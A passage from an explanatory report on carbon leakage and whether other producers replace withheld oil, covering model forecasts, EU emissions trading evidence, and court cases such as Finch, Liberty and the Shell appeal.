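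A coalition's share of output is an imperfect measure of its weight, however. The OECD countries produce 30 per cent of the world's oil but account for 49 per cent of spending on exploration, the activity that responds most to taxes. This helps explain how a tax in those countries alone could achieve two-thirds of the effect of a worldwide tax. The oil price would also rise less than under a worldwide tax ($14 to $16 a barrel by 2100, against $23 to $27), so the higher price would offset less of the tax for OECD producers.

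Other countries' climate action can matter even more. SEI reports that Erickson and Lazarus estimated that ending US federal leases for oil, gas and coal could cut emissions in 2030 by between 4 million and 210 million tonnes. The low figure applies if the United States and other countries do little else about climate change, and the high one if fossil fuel supplies are shrinking and cheap renewable energy is widely available.

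The estimates depend partly on the type of fuel. Most are for oil, which trades on a world market. Gas markets are more regional because gas depends largely on pipelines, and cutting gas supply may increase coal use. Ahlvik and colleagues left gas out, as did Fæhn and colleagues. Holtsmark adds that most Norwegian gas goes to Europe, where the EU caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry, so a cut in exports might not change the total. Resources for the Future included gas and applied the oil leakage rate to it. It estimated that expanded leasing would add 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, but only 0.9 billion after allowing for the other fuels that the gas might displace.

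### Matching limits on supply and demand

Prest argues that equal limits on extraction and consumption leave the world price unchanged and so cause no leakage.

In the market from the earlier calculation, withdrawing a million barrels a day leads producers to add 560,000 and buyers to use 440,000 fewer. One country in that market could cut its extraction by 3 million barrels a day, cut its use by the same amount, or do both.

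| Policy | Change in price | Response of producers | Response of buyers | Fall in world oil use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract 3 million less | +$3.20 | +1.68 million | −1.32 million | 1.32 million |
| Use 3 million less | −$3.20 | −1.68 million | +1.32 million | 1.68 million |
| Both | none | none | none | 3 million |

With both policies in place, leakage is zero. In this simple market, the combined fall of 3 million barrels is exactly the sum of 1.32 and 1.68 million, so neither policy makes the other more effective, although Prest calls the result a synergy. The benefit of combining them is that the price doesn't change, so closing the country's wells doesn't raise costs for its drivers or earnings for foreign producers.

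Fæhn and colleagues' model gives nearly the same sum for Norway, with a net reduction of 0.35 tonnes for each tonne cut from extraction and 0.68 for each tonne cut from consumption. The total slightly exceeds 1 because Norway also avoids the emissions from pumping the oil. But Norway produces about 2 per cent of the world's oil and uses less than 0.3 per cent, so even if Norwegians stopped using oil, the drop in consumption would match only about a seventh of the country's output. A country can realistically match a full production cut only if it uses roughly as much oil as it produces.

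A country's best mix of cuts in fuel extraction and consumption is not necessarily the one that cancels leakage. As Holtsmark describes Hoel's 1994 analysis, the best mix depends on the cost of each kind of cut, the leakage it causes, and whether the country exports or imports fuel. Cutting extraction raises the fuel price, which benefits exporters and hurts importers. Fæhn and colleagues cite a calculation in which the OECD countries, as net importers, would do best to subsidise their oil production. For Norway, they found that about two-thirds of a given cut in global emissions should come from extracting less, despite the higher leakage, because some ageing fields earn so little that closing them early is cheap. Relying on lower consumption alone would more than double the cost.

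Price changes also affect whether a coalition holds together. If members limit only their consumption, fuel becomes cheaper, and a country that leaves can buy more of it. Asheim and Harstad (2026), in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, conclude that the treaties best able to withstand such temptations to leave balance limits on consumption and extraction. Limits on extraction alone raise the price. In Ahlvik and colleagues' model, oil producers outside the OECD profit from that increase, which gives them a reason to stay out.

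## Did predicted leakage show up when it could be measured?

Most studies that look for leakage after a policy has taken effect concern carbon prices on industry, so they test the other kind of leakage, in which a country limits its use of fossil fuels and emissions rise abroad. They cannot show directly how much forgone oil other producers replace. But economists forecast industrial leakage with the same kind of reasoning about prices and elasticities, and they have had about two decades to compare forecasts made before a policy takes effect with measurements made afterwards.

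The main testing ground is the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005. It caps the total emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries. Owners must hand in a permit, called an allowance, for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Because they can buy and sell allowances, emissions have a price, which steelmakers in Turkey or India do not pay.

### What the models predicted

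Most forecasts of leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, which represent the world economy as a set of linked markets. Researchers choose formulas for how buyers and producers react to prices, and fit them so that the model reproduces a database of what each country's industries bought and sold in a given year. They then add a carbon price in some countries and calculate how prices, production and emissions change everywhere, which gives the leakage rate.

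The predicted leakage rate depends heavily on the Armington elasticity, which describes how readily buyers switch between domestic and imported versions of a product. If the elasticity is 4, a 1 per cent rise in the price of domestic steel relative to foreign steel cuts the ratio of domestic to foreign steel bought by about 4 per cent. Modellers usually take this number from past trade data. The models also include leakage through cheaper fuel.

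*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage rates typically fell between 5 and 25 per cent, with a mean of 14. The mean dropped to 6 per cent with a border carbon adjustment, which charges importers for the emissions caused by making their goods. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared several models of the same policy, in which a group of rich countries cuts global emissions by 10 per cent. Estimated leakage ranged from 5 to 19 per cent, and the mean fell from 12 to 8 per cent with a border adjustment.

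These two sets of results agree partly because they overlap. Fourteen of the 25 studies in Branger and Quirion's sample appeared in a journal issue based on the same model comparison, whose participants used a common dataset and harmonised assumptions. Branger and Quirion also note that modellers compare their results with earlier work and can adjust their settings, which may make the estimates more similar.

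A later review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found more leakage and much more disagreement, with a mean of 27 per cent across 25 modelling studies and a range from −8 to 90 per cent. Its sample includes models of single industries and regional electricity markets, and models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than the others. As with oil, predicted leakage falls when more countries take part, by nearly 5 points for each additional 10 per cent of world emissions covered.

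### What happened to trade

If carbon prices drove production out of Europe, Europe should have started importing more carbon embodied in goods. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked for this in world trade data in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* They calculated embodied carbon from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from others, so that the emissions of a steel beam include those of the power station that supplied the mill. They then compared trade flows with four measures of how strict the policy was and found no evidence of leakage. In preliminary results for an earlier version, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, they estimated that carbon costs ranged from 0.1 to 50 per cent of a product's price. With so much variation, a strong link between carbon costs and imports should have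 been visible, but they found none.

Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, looked at individual companies instead. They had official records of French factories' fuel use, including years before the system began, and matched each regulated manufacturer with similar unregulated ones. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 per cent in 2005–2007 and 16 per cent in 2008–2012 relative to the matched firms, without measurably reducing output or employment. They appear to have invested in cleaner equipment, which reduced emissions per euro of output.

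A company could also cut its own emissions by buying its dirtiest components from abroad. Colmer and colleagues estimated that regulated firms' imports rose by 4.5 per cent in the later period, with a margin of error from a fall of about 10 per cent to a rise of about 19 per cent. They used the top of that range to calculate how much of the fall in emissions intensity (emissions per euro of output) imports could explain. Before the system began, firms with 1 per cent more imports had about 0.1 per cent lower emissions intensity, so a 19 per cent rise in imports would go with a fall of 1.8 per cent, about a tenth of the fall they measured. The calculation relies on a simple correlation, and foreign suppliers may emit more per tonne than French ones, so the true upper limit could be higher.

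That upper limit is about 10 per cent, and the economy-wide models predicted 12 to 14 per cent on average. So the French results do not contradict the models, especially since the models also include leakage through cheaper fuel, which a comparison of French firms cannot detect.

### Studies that did find leakage

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, set emission limits for 37 industrialised countries and the EU but none for China or India. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) estimated the carbon embodied in trade between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the costs of trading, and controlled for anything that affected a country's trade with all its partners in a given year. Countries with Kyoto limits imported about 8 per cent more carbon from countries without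 them than they otherwise would have. The effect was clear in at least five industries, including metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood products.

Aichele and Felbermayr also studied each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by everything its people consume, wherever the goods were made. Kyoto limits cut emissions within the committed countries by about 7 per cent but did not reduce their footprints. Taken at face value, this suggests that imports cancelled the whole gain, which is much more leakage than most models had predicted.

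The timing gives some reason for doubt. Most members ratified the protocol in 2002, soon after China joined the World Trade Organization and its exports began to grow rapidly. Allowing for each country's trade in each year removes China's general boom from the trade estimate, but not a boom that happened to favour European buyers over American ones. The data also end in 2007, the year before the Kyoto limits took effect. Aichele and Felbermayr assume that committed countries already had stricter policies by then, but say this is hard to test.

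Some newer studies of the EU system also find leakage. Wang and Kuusi (2024), in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, used a gravity model with newer OECD data and found that the system had raised the carbon content of EU imports and lowered that of its exports. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, found that French firms bought a growing share of their carbon-priced products from outside the EU during the 2010s, as the policy became stricter. That share rose by 4.3 percentage points after the system began.

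Coster and colleagues and Colmer and colleagues both studied France, and their results are compatible. Colmer and colleagues' study stopped in 2012 and looked at how much firms imported. A firm that replaces a German supplier with a Turkish one shifts emissions outside the system without importing any more. Comparing costs also doesn't fully explain how the EU system affects trade within Europe. Klement (2026), in *The impact of emissions trading schemes on trade*, describes research by Angelo de Santis and colleagues in which imports from other EU countries rose as the system expanded, and credits the common rules with making trade easier. This finding does not rule out a shift towards outside suppliers, because imports from inside and outside the EU can rise together.

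Chen and colleagues pooled the ex post studies they judged to have a low risk of bias. In the table, a positive number means that activity or emissions rose outside the scheme. The rows are in different units, so the sizes should not be compared with one another or with the models' leakage rates.

| What the studies measured | Evidence | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 13 estimates, 3 studies | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
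| Electricity trade between US states | 60 estimates, 4 studies | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions shifted within a company | 4 studies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment outside the scheme | 25 estimates, 4 studies | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The average effect is clearly above zero only for investment. Studies found that French and German companies set up more subsidiaries outside the system, particularly in industries that trade a lot or can move easily. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, modelled how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm puts new capacity there. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work by D'Arcangelo and Galeotti found investment leakage in polluting industries but a small effect overall.

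For electricity, the forecasts and the measurements are fairly consistent. Several north-eastern US states cap emissions from their power stations, and neighbouring states outside the cap have generated more electricity to sell to them, much of it from gas. Estimates of the increase in gas power vary widely, while the increase in coal power outside the cap is small but statistically significant. Total emissions can still fall if gas power outside the cap replaces coal power inside it. Electricity generation can shift between states easily because buyers cannot tell one state's electricity from another's and the power lines already exist. Steel and paper vary more in quality and cost more to ship, so leakage in those goods may be a poor guide to leakage in a uniform product such as crude oil.

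### Do the models exaggerate?

Models predict leakage and trade studies mostly find none, but the two measure different things. Models estimate how much of an emission cut reappears elsewhere, while trade studies estimate the percentage change in imports. Suppose an industry emits 100 million tonnes and competing imports embody 50 million. If a carbon price cuts the industry's emissions by 15 million tonnes and 14 per cent of the cut leaks through trade, foreign emissions rise by 2.1 million tonnes, or about 4 per cent of the carbon in those imports. That is close to the 4.5 per cent rise in imports that Colmer and colleagues measured and could not distinguish from zero. A study with that margin of error would probably miss leakage of the size the models predict.

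Trade studies also leave out leakage through fuel markets. In most models, this leakage is larger than leakage through trade in goods, according to the European Parliament's *Economic assessment of Carbon Leakage and Carbon Border Adjustment* (2020). As with the oil taxes, comparing countries cannot reveal a change in the world fuel price, so the lack of ex post evidence for this channel is only weak evidence against it.

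Low carbon prices could also explain why studies found little leakage. The price of an EU allowance rose above €30 soon after the system began, then halved in April 2006 when it became clear that companies had more allowances than they needed. By the end of 2007 those allowances were almost worthless. Prices recovered to €30 in 2008 but then fell to between €8 and €15 for the rest of the period to 2012. Few companies would move a steelworks to avoid a cost that might disappear within a year. According to a report published by the UK government, the system's effects are also hard to separate from those of the wider economy when the allowance price is low.

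Leakage can occur even when the carbon price is low. In China's regional trial schemes, the price averaged only about $5 a tonne, yet studies covering just four years found that companies moved both investment and emissions outside the schemes. Moving production to another Chinese province is probably easier than moving it to another country. In Japan, however, companies covered by schemes in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at their unregulated sites (negative leakage), perhaps because they applied the same energy-saving measures everywhere.

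Free allowances are a more persuasive explanation for the null results in the EU. Manufacturers received most of their allowances free during the years that most studies cover. In theory this should not matter, because a company that emits less can sell its spare allowances, so each tonne it emits still costs it the market price. Colmer and colleagues set the explanation aside for that reason. But if a company loses its free allowances when it closes a factory or cuts output, it has a reason to keep producing in the EU. The models without a border adjustment describe a carbon price without this protection, so a null result under free allocation is a weak test of their predictions.

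Willemaers's *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions* suggests that free allowances did affect what companies did. It uses data from 2015 to 2023 to compare installations by how much they lost in a one-off reduction in free allowances in 2021. The fall in emissions could reflect cleaner production, which does not cause leakage, or lower output, which may. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, points out that industrial emissions fell by less than 9 per cent between 2013 and 2022, while those of the energy sector, which faced stricter rules, fell by nearly 30 per cent. Researchers may have found so little leakage partly because industry had cut its emissions so little.

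Leakage may also take time to appear. An existing factory is a sunk cost, so its owner may keep running it for decades while building the next one elsewhere. Ahlvik and colleagues found the same pattern in oil, where taxes affected exploration but not existing conventional wells. If industry behaves similarly, investment should move before trade does, as it does in the pooled studies. Many models assume that capital cannot move between countries, so they may understate long-run leakage even if they overstate it in the short run.

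The EU is replacing free allowances with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser for the emissions from producing them. The charge has been fully in force since January 2026 (Neder 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). The change should eventually provide a better test of leakage, since European companies will pay for more of their emissions, but less than a year of data exists. In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Dolphin (2026) estimates that the charge adds only 0.1 per cent to the value of EU imports, averaged over all goods, including those it does not cover.

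Some exporters reacted between October 2023 and the end of 2025, when importers had to report emissions but not yet pay for them. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade* (Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues, 2026) linked shipment records to emission estimates for individual Indian steelmakers. Those with high emissions sold significantly less to the EU during this phase, while those with low emissions kept up their exports. Global emissions would fall only if the high-emission mills also made less steel, but they could have sold the same steel in India or elsewhere.

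The charge applies to imports, so it does not help a European steelmaker compete in markets outside the EU. Haas (2026), in *EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances*, reports that Christoph Böhringer, who co-wrote the 2012 model comparison, and Knut Einar Rosendahl conclude that the charge could protect heavy industry, especially steelmakers that export, less than free allowances did. Leakage might therefore rise as free allowances disappear, even with a border charge.

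### Using energy prices as a stand-in

Economists can estimate how industry would respond to a strict carbon price by studying differences in energy prices across countries and years, because a carbon price mainly makes energy more expensive. Fowlie and Reguant (2020), in *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets*, used about a decade of changes in US energy prices relative to foreign ones to estimate how production, imports and exports respond in each manufacturing industry. They then calculated a market transfer rate, the amount by which foreign output rises for each unit that American producers give up. This is the same measure as the replacement rate for oil, applied to goods such as steel or glass. They combined it with the emissions intensity of production and simulated a carbon tax on the whole US economy. Without any protection for industry, their median estimate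 is that 46 per cent of the reduction in emissions would leak abroad.

An earlier study by Joseph Aldy and William Pizer also used energy prices and found very small effects on net imports. It concluded that the costs of protecting industry from leakage might outweigh the benefits. Fowlie and Reguant also found very small effects but drew a different conclusion because leakage is a ratio. If a carbon tax cuts US output of a product from 100 million tonnes to 99 million and imports rise by half a million tonnes, the change in trade is tiny, but foreign producers have replaced half the lost output. If they emit more per tonne, more than half of the emissions saving is gone.

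Fowlie and Reguant's baseline model fixes emissions per tonne of output, so producers can cut emissions only by producing less. Colmer and colleagues found that French manufacturers cut emissions mainly by producing more cleanly, which leaves no lost output for foreign competitors to replace. To the extent that American companies did the same, leakage would be below 46 per cent. But the estimate covers only trade in goods, and leakage through cheaper fuel would add to it.

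Leakage estimates also vary widely between industries. Fowlie and Reguant cite estimates close to zero for American nitrogen fertiliser, 20 to 73 per cent for European cement and 90 per cent for electricity in one US study. Their own estimates are low for industries that emit a lot but trade little.

### Why replaced oil is hard to see

Almost no direct measurements of leakage exist for oil extraction, partly because one producer's withdrawal is too small to notice. In the earlier example market, closing a field that produces 50,000 barrels a day would lead producers around the world to add 28,000 barrels a day over several years. It would raise the price by about five cents, while the oil price often moves by more than a dollar in a day. Even if Norway stopped producing its roughly 2 million barrels a day, other producers would add 1.1 million, about as much as world output grows in an ordinary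 year.

Wars, strikes and embargoes sometimes remove enough oil to make other producers' response visible. Because they raise the price for reasons unrelated to those producers' costs, economists can also use them to estimate how supply responds to price. In late 1978 and early 1979, strikes and revolution cut Iran's output by nearly 5 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia and others made up only part of the loss, and the price more than doubled by 1980.

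In August 1990, Iraq invaded Kuwait, and an embargo took both countries' oil off the market, a loss of more than 4 million barrels a day. This time Saudi Arabia had a lot of idle capacity and used it. By the end of the year, world output had roughly returned to its pre-invasion level, and the price, which had about doubled, fell back early in 1991. Other producers replaced nearly all the lost oil within months, far more than the small short-run supply elasticities would suggest.

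The 1990 episode supports the objection that OPEC could cancel a country's cut, since one member replaced most of a large loss. But Saudi Arabia had unusual reasons to replace it: an Iraqi army was on its border, its allies wanted cheaper oil, and it expected Kuwait's oil to return. A government that stops licensing new fields withdraws oil gradually and permanently, and no producer can keep replacing it from idle wells for decades. Other countries would have to find and develop new fields, and a disruption of a few months doesn't show whether they would.

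The closest thing to a long withdrawal is OPEC's attempt to keep prices high after 1979. By 1985 its output had fallen by about half. Producers outside the cartel pumped more, partly from new fields in the North Sea and Mexico, and the world used less oil than in 1979. Both responses in the replacement formula are therefore visible, but they were also partly why OPEC had to cut so much. Dividing other producers' extra output by OPEC's cut would therefore not give a replacement rate.

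## Who gains from a high or a low substitution estimate, and how have the claims been tested?

Nobody can observe replacement directly, so people who argue about it rely on models and on what companies say they would do, and self-interest can influence both. An oil company that wants to open a field benefits if officials believe others would supply the same oil if it didn't, much as an AI company benefits if the public believes rivals would build its next model anyway. A steelmaker benefits if officials believe it will move abroad unless they compensate it. Campaigners against drilling benefit from low substitution estimates, as do people who sell credits for oil left in the ground.

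### Free allowances for companies that might leave

Manufacturers in the EU carbon market received most of their allowances free from 2005. The European Commission planned to auction more of them from 2013. Each factory's free allowances would be based on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product, falling from 80 per cent of that benchmark in 2013 to 30 per cent in 2020. Carbon-intensive industries warned that they would lose business to competitors abroad, and EU lawmakers let industries at risk of leakage keep free allowances at 100 per cent of the benchmark.

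The Commission could not observe how likely each company was to leave, and the companies had a reason to exaggerate the risk, so it relied on two measures. Carbon intensity is what an industry would pay if it had to buy all its allowances, as a share of the value it adds. Trade intensity is its imports and exports as a share of the EU market. An industry qualified if its carbon intensity was above 5 per cent and its trade intensity above 10 per cent, or if either was above 30 per cent.

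Martin, Muûls and colleagues tested whether these rules picked out the right companies (*Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014). In late 2009 they telephoned managers at 761 manufacturers in six European countries and asked whether carbon prices would force them to outsource production or close the site. Interviewers scored the answers from 1 (no effect) to 5 (complete closure), with 3 for a loss of at least 10 per cent of production or jobs. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers.

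The average score was 1.87, or 2.14 among companies in the carbon market. The average manager in each industry did not expect to close the site and move abroad. These low scores are fairly persuasive because managers had an interest in overstating the danger. The interviewers also told managers to assume they would stop receiving free allowances, since expecting to keep them could have lowered the scores. The scores did not jump at the thresholds where an industry began to qualify for free allowances.

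Scores were highest in industries such as glass, cement and steel, and rose with carbon intensity but not with trade intensity. Yet most of the qualifying industries had qualified on trade intensity alone. Industries that did not qualify produced only about 15 per cent of the emissions.

Martin and colleagues also asked how a manager's answer would change if the company received free allowances for 80 per cent of its emissions. A free allowance prevents leakage only if it changes what the company does, so it has no such effect on a company that would stay without it or leave despite it. From the answers, they calculated that the 2013 rules gave away allowances for about 52 per cent of emissions, but that 13 per cent, given to the right companies, would have kept the risk of carbon leakage equally low. Protecting the same number of jobs would have taken only 1.6 per cent. In an earlier draft,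 they put the overcompensation at €6.7 billion a year.

These figures depend on a rough conversion of scores into probabilities, in which a 3 counts as a 10 per cent chance of leaving and a 4 as 55 per cent. On the same conversion, about 23 per cent of the emissions were still at risk of moving under the 2013 rules, because so many allowances went to companies that were not going to leave. The figures therefore do not mean that the industries invented the danger. The European Climate Foundation, a funder of the interviews, also had some interest in the results, since it supports climate campaigns.

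### Offshore oil and the missing foreign drivers

The US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) leases the seabed to oil companies and also assesses how the leases affect the climate. Its report *OCS Oil and Natural Gas* (Wolvovsky and Anderson 2016) compared emissions under the bureau's 2017–2022 leasing plan with emissions if it issued no new leases. The totals were similar, and the bureau wrote in the foreword that American emissions might rise slightly without the leases.

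The result followed from assuming that foreign oil would replace the oil left in the seabed, and that producing and shipping it would cause more emissions. The bureau's model also held foreign oil consumption constant. If a withdrawal raises the world price, drivers everywhere use a little less oil, but the model included only the reduction in American use.

Leaving foreign buyers out of a model can turn a moderate replacement rate into an almost complete one. At the average elasticities, other producers replace 56 of every 100 barrels withdrawn, and buyers do without the other 44. Americans use about a fifth of the world's oil. If they also account for a fifth of the drop in consumption, a model without foreign buyers would include only about 9 of those 44 barrels and treat the remaining 91 of the 100 as replaced.

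According to the foreword, the analysis did not fully capture the global market because of "analytical constraints". Prest and colleagues still cite the report as an example of the perfect-substitution claim. The assumption suited an agency whose job includes leasing, but that does not show why the agency chose it.

Norway has had a similar dispute over commissioned studies. Some concluded that extra Norwegian output would lower global emissions, largely because the gas would displace coal. Fæhn and colleagues had found that extra oil output would raise them. Extra gas lowers emissions if it replaces coal in European power stations, but raises them if it replaces wind or solar power. A consultant can therefore produce either result by choosing what the gas is assumed to replace, and a reader who sees only the net figure will not know which assumption the consultant made.

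### Campaigners and sellers of credits

Campaign groups have the opposite interest. *Lifting the Crude Oil Export Ban* (Stockman 2015) attacked the view that new oil entirely displaces oil from elsewhere. It appeared in December 2015, when Congress was about to lift a ban on exporting American crude. Stockman, who works for Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, pointed out that American shale output had surged, Saudi Arabia had defended its market share instead of the price, the price had collapsed, and the world had begun to use much more oil. These events are good evidence against the idea that OPEC always holds the price steady, but they can't be used to calculate a replacement rate, because Saudi Arabia's decision changed supply at the same time.

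Stockman did not insist on a low rate, however, and used the same figure as Michael Levi, the analyst who had also criticised the Keystone XL estimate. Levi now assumed that half of any extra American oil would displace other oil. Stockman objected that Levi deducted leakage from the effect of exporting oil but not from the effect of rules that limit fossil fuel use. If exports would add 80 million tonnes of emissions a year before leakage and the government's plan for power stations would save 240 million, a 50 per cent deduction from both would leave exports undoing 40 of 120 million tonnes, or a third of the saving. Any other rate would also give a third if applied to both. The true rates probably differ, since one policy concerns oil and the other mainly coal and gas, but that does not justify setting one at zero.

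Sellers of credits for retired wells have a more direct financial interest, because a lower replacement rate gives them more credits to sell. An average barrel causes 520 kilograms of emissions. If the replacement oil is of the same quality, the credit would be about 230 kilograms at a replacement rate of 56 per cent, 354 kilograms at 32 per cent and 94 kilograms at 82 per cent. The last two rates are the lowest and highest that the elasticities in Prest and colleagues' review allow. A seller could therefore earn almost four times as much from the same well by using one pair of published elasticities instead of another.

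The support from Onyx Transition is a reason to examine the work of Prest and colleagues closely. Their central estimate does not seem to favour sellers, since it is close to the rate for Norway and well above the original Keystone estimate. The demand elasticities they left out lie at both extremes, and anyone who distrusts the choice can put other numbers into the formula.

Supporters of a particular climate policy can also have a stake in the estimate. Canada's Ecofiscal Commission, which promoted carbon pricing, concluded that leakage would cancel most of the benefit of Canadian production cuts. It cited the economist Trevor Tombe's estimates of what blocking pipelines would cost Alberta for each tonne of emissions avoided. Such figures are very sensitive to the replacement rate, because a higher rate reduces the number of tonnes avoided but not the cost to Alberta. At a rate of 90 per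 cent, each tonne avoided costs five times as much as at 50 per cent.

### American courts and perfect substitution

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major project and compare them with the effects of not going ahead. If an agency assumes that others would replace all the fuel a project would supply, the comparison shows no difference. Several groups have therefore challenged that assumption in court.

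The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal land, had defended its 2010 coal leases in this way. The four leases, in Wyoming, would extend the life of two mines that together produced about a fifth of American coal. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the assessment and the leasing decisions were "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for decisions that lack a rational basis.

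The judges reasoned that the bureau had offered no data showing that other mines could fill the gap at a similar price, and that its assumption contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. Yet the bureau itself expected replacement coal to cost more, and an official forecast it relied on included a case in which coal prices were 52 per cent higher in 2030 and coal use 16 per cent lower. Dividing the change in use by the change in price gives a demand elasticity of about −0.3, not zero.

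The ruling was narrower than its language suggests. The judges ordered the bureau to revise its assessment but did not cancel the leases, and mining had already begun on three of the four tracts. They did not require the bureau to use a particular economic model or state what the replacement rate was. One of the three judges agreed with the opinion's economics but declined to join its remarks on climate science.

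BOEM's model came before another appeals court in a case about Liberty, a proposed artificial drilling island off northern Alaska. The bureau estimated that producing and burning Liberty's 120 million barrels would cause about 65 million tonnes of emissions. It estimated that leaving the oil in the ground would cause 90 million, because the replacement would come from places with weaker environmental rules. If oil alone replaced every barrel, it would have to cause about 750 kilograms of emissions per barrel to reach that total, well above the average for Canada's oil sands. With the average replacement rate and oil of average quality, the replacement would cause about 35 million tonnes, so leaving Liberty's oil in the ground would cut emissions by about 30 million tonnes instead of adding 25 million.

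In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the bureau could subtract the emissions of replacement fuel but objected that it had left out foreign oil consumption. The court held that the bureau had to estimate the resulting emissions or explain thoroughly why it could not, and cancelled its approval of the project, partly on other grounds. The court gave the bureau's judgment little deference because the economics of greenhouse gases was outside the bureau's expertise.

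The bureau had also argued that Liberty was too small to affect foreign consumption noticeably. The judges rejected this because the bureau cited no evidence for it. The argument is also economically flawed, because buyers do without the same share of the lost oil from a small field as from a larger one.

Afterwards BOEM reviewed its models, and it now publishes estimates that include foreign markets. But its *2023-2028 Proposed Program* says that the bureau does not use the social cost of these full lifecycle emissions in leasing decisions, because of earlier court rulings and limits in the law. According to *An Analysis of, and Communicating, Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a conference presentation, the bureau's analyses had consistently found that leasing hardly changed domestic emissions. But starting with the 2024–2029 programme, they showed significant reductions in natural gas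 use when new offshore production does not go ahead.

### Rulings in 2025

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The justices held that the agency approving the railway did not have to assess the effects of separate projects, such as new drilling or refining, and that judges should defer substantially to agencies on how far an assessment must go. An agency that claims perfect substitution without evidence may still fail the basic test of rational decision-making, but judges now have less reason to examine such claims closely.

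Two weeks later the Ninth Circuit, which had also ruled on Liberty, decided *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bureau of Land Management* (2025), a case about Willow, a ConocoPhillips oil project in Alaska. A lower court had cancelled the first approval in 2021, partly because the bureau had ignored emissions from foreign consumption. The bureau then estimated the changes in both domestic and foreign consumption, a better estimate of replacement that satisfied the law, and approved a smaller version of the project. The Ninth Circuit upheld the bureau's treatment of emissions from burning the oil that Willow might lead companies to develop later. It sent the approval back because the bureau had not explained whether the smaller project met the bureau's own standard for developing the whole field, but it let the approval stand in the meantime.

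### Britain and Norway

The main British case is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). Surrey's council had approved an oil project without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. According to Leigh Day's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others*, a memorandum by the claimant's solicitors, the court held that the permission was unlawful because the environmental assessment left out these emissions and the council's reasons for leaving them out were flawed. The judges split three to two, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Failure by council to consider downstream greenhouse gas emissions*.

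In the majority judgment, Lord Leggatt cited a United Nations report's estimate that each barrel left undeveloped reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run, which is a replacement rate of 40 to 80 per cent. The decision did not depend on any such rate. Under the ruling, a developer can still argue that other oil would replace its own, but it must now include the emissions from its own oil in the assessment.

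Other judges applied the ruling. In September 2024 the High Court in London cancelled permission for a coal mine near Whitehaven in north-west England. The mine's supporters had said its coal would replace American coal, but the judge called the assumption that the mine would cause no net increase in emissions legally flawed. In January 2025 Scotland's Court of Session held that the approvals of Jackdaw and Rosebank were unlawful because they did not account for the emissions from burning the fuel. The government had to decide on Jackdaw again, and approved it in October 2026 after taking those emissions into account.

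Norway's Supreme Court upheld exploration licences in the Barents Sea in 2020, and its majority described the net effect of exported oil and gas on emissions as complicated and disputed. In May 2025 the EFTA Court, which interprets European rules for Norway, advised that the emissions from burning oil and gas count as effects of the project that extracts them. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that Norway had not violated human rights by issuing the licences, but said that states must quantify the emissions from burning the oil and gas, including those abroad, before they authorise production.

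### Shell and the argument from other sellers

The replacement argument had most success in the Netherlands. In 2021, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, a court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell appealed. In November 2024 The Hague Court of Appeal agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but it could not determine what percentage applied to Shell and dismissed all of Milieudefensie's claims. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* describes the risk of replacement by other companies as central to the court's reasoning.

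On emissions from customers, the judges reasoned that Shell could obey the order by no longer reselling fuel it buys from other producers. Other traders would then sell the same fuel, and global emissions would not fall. This is a good argument about reselling, because the oil still reaches the market, so its price does not rise and nobody has a reason to use less. It does not apply to extraction, because if Shell left its own oil in the ground, the price would rise and buyers would do without part of that oil.

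Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, made a similar point when he said that a court ruling would not reduce overall customer demand for petrol, diesel or gas (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. The court can examine whether the lower court applied the law correctly and explained its findings well enough, but it cannot consider new facts. A judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

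### Who has to prove it

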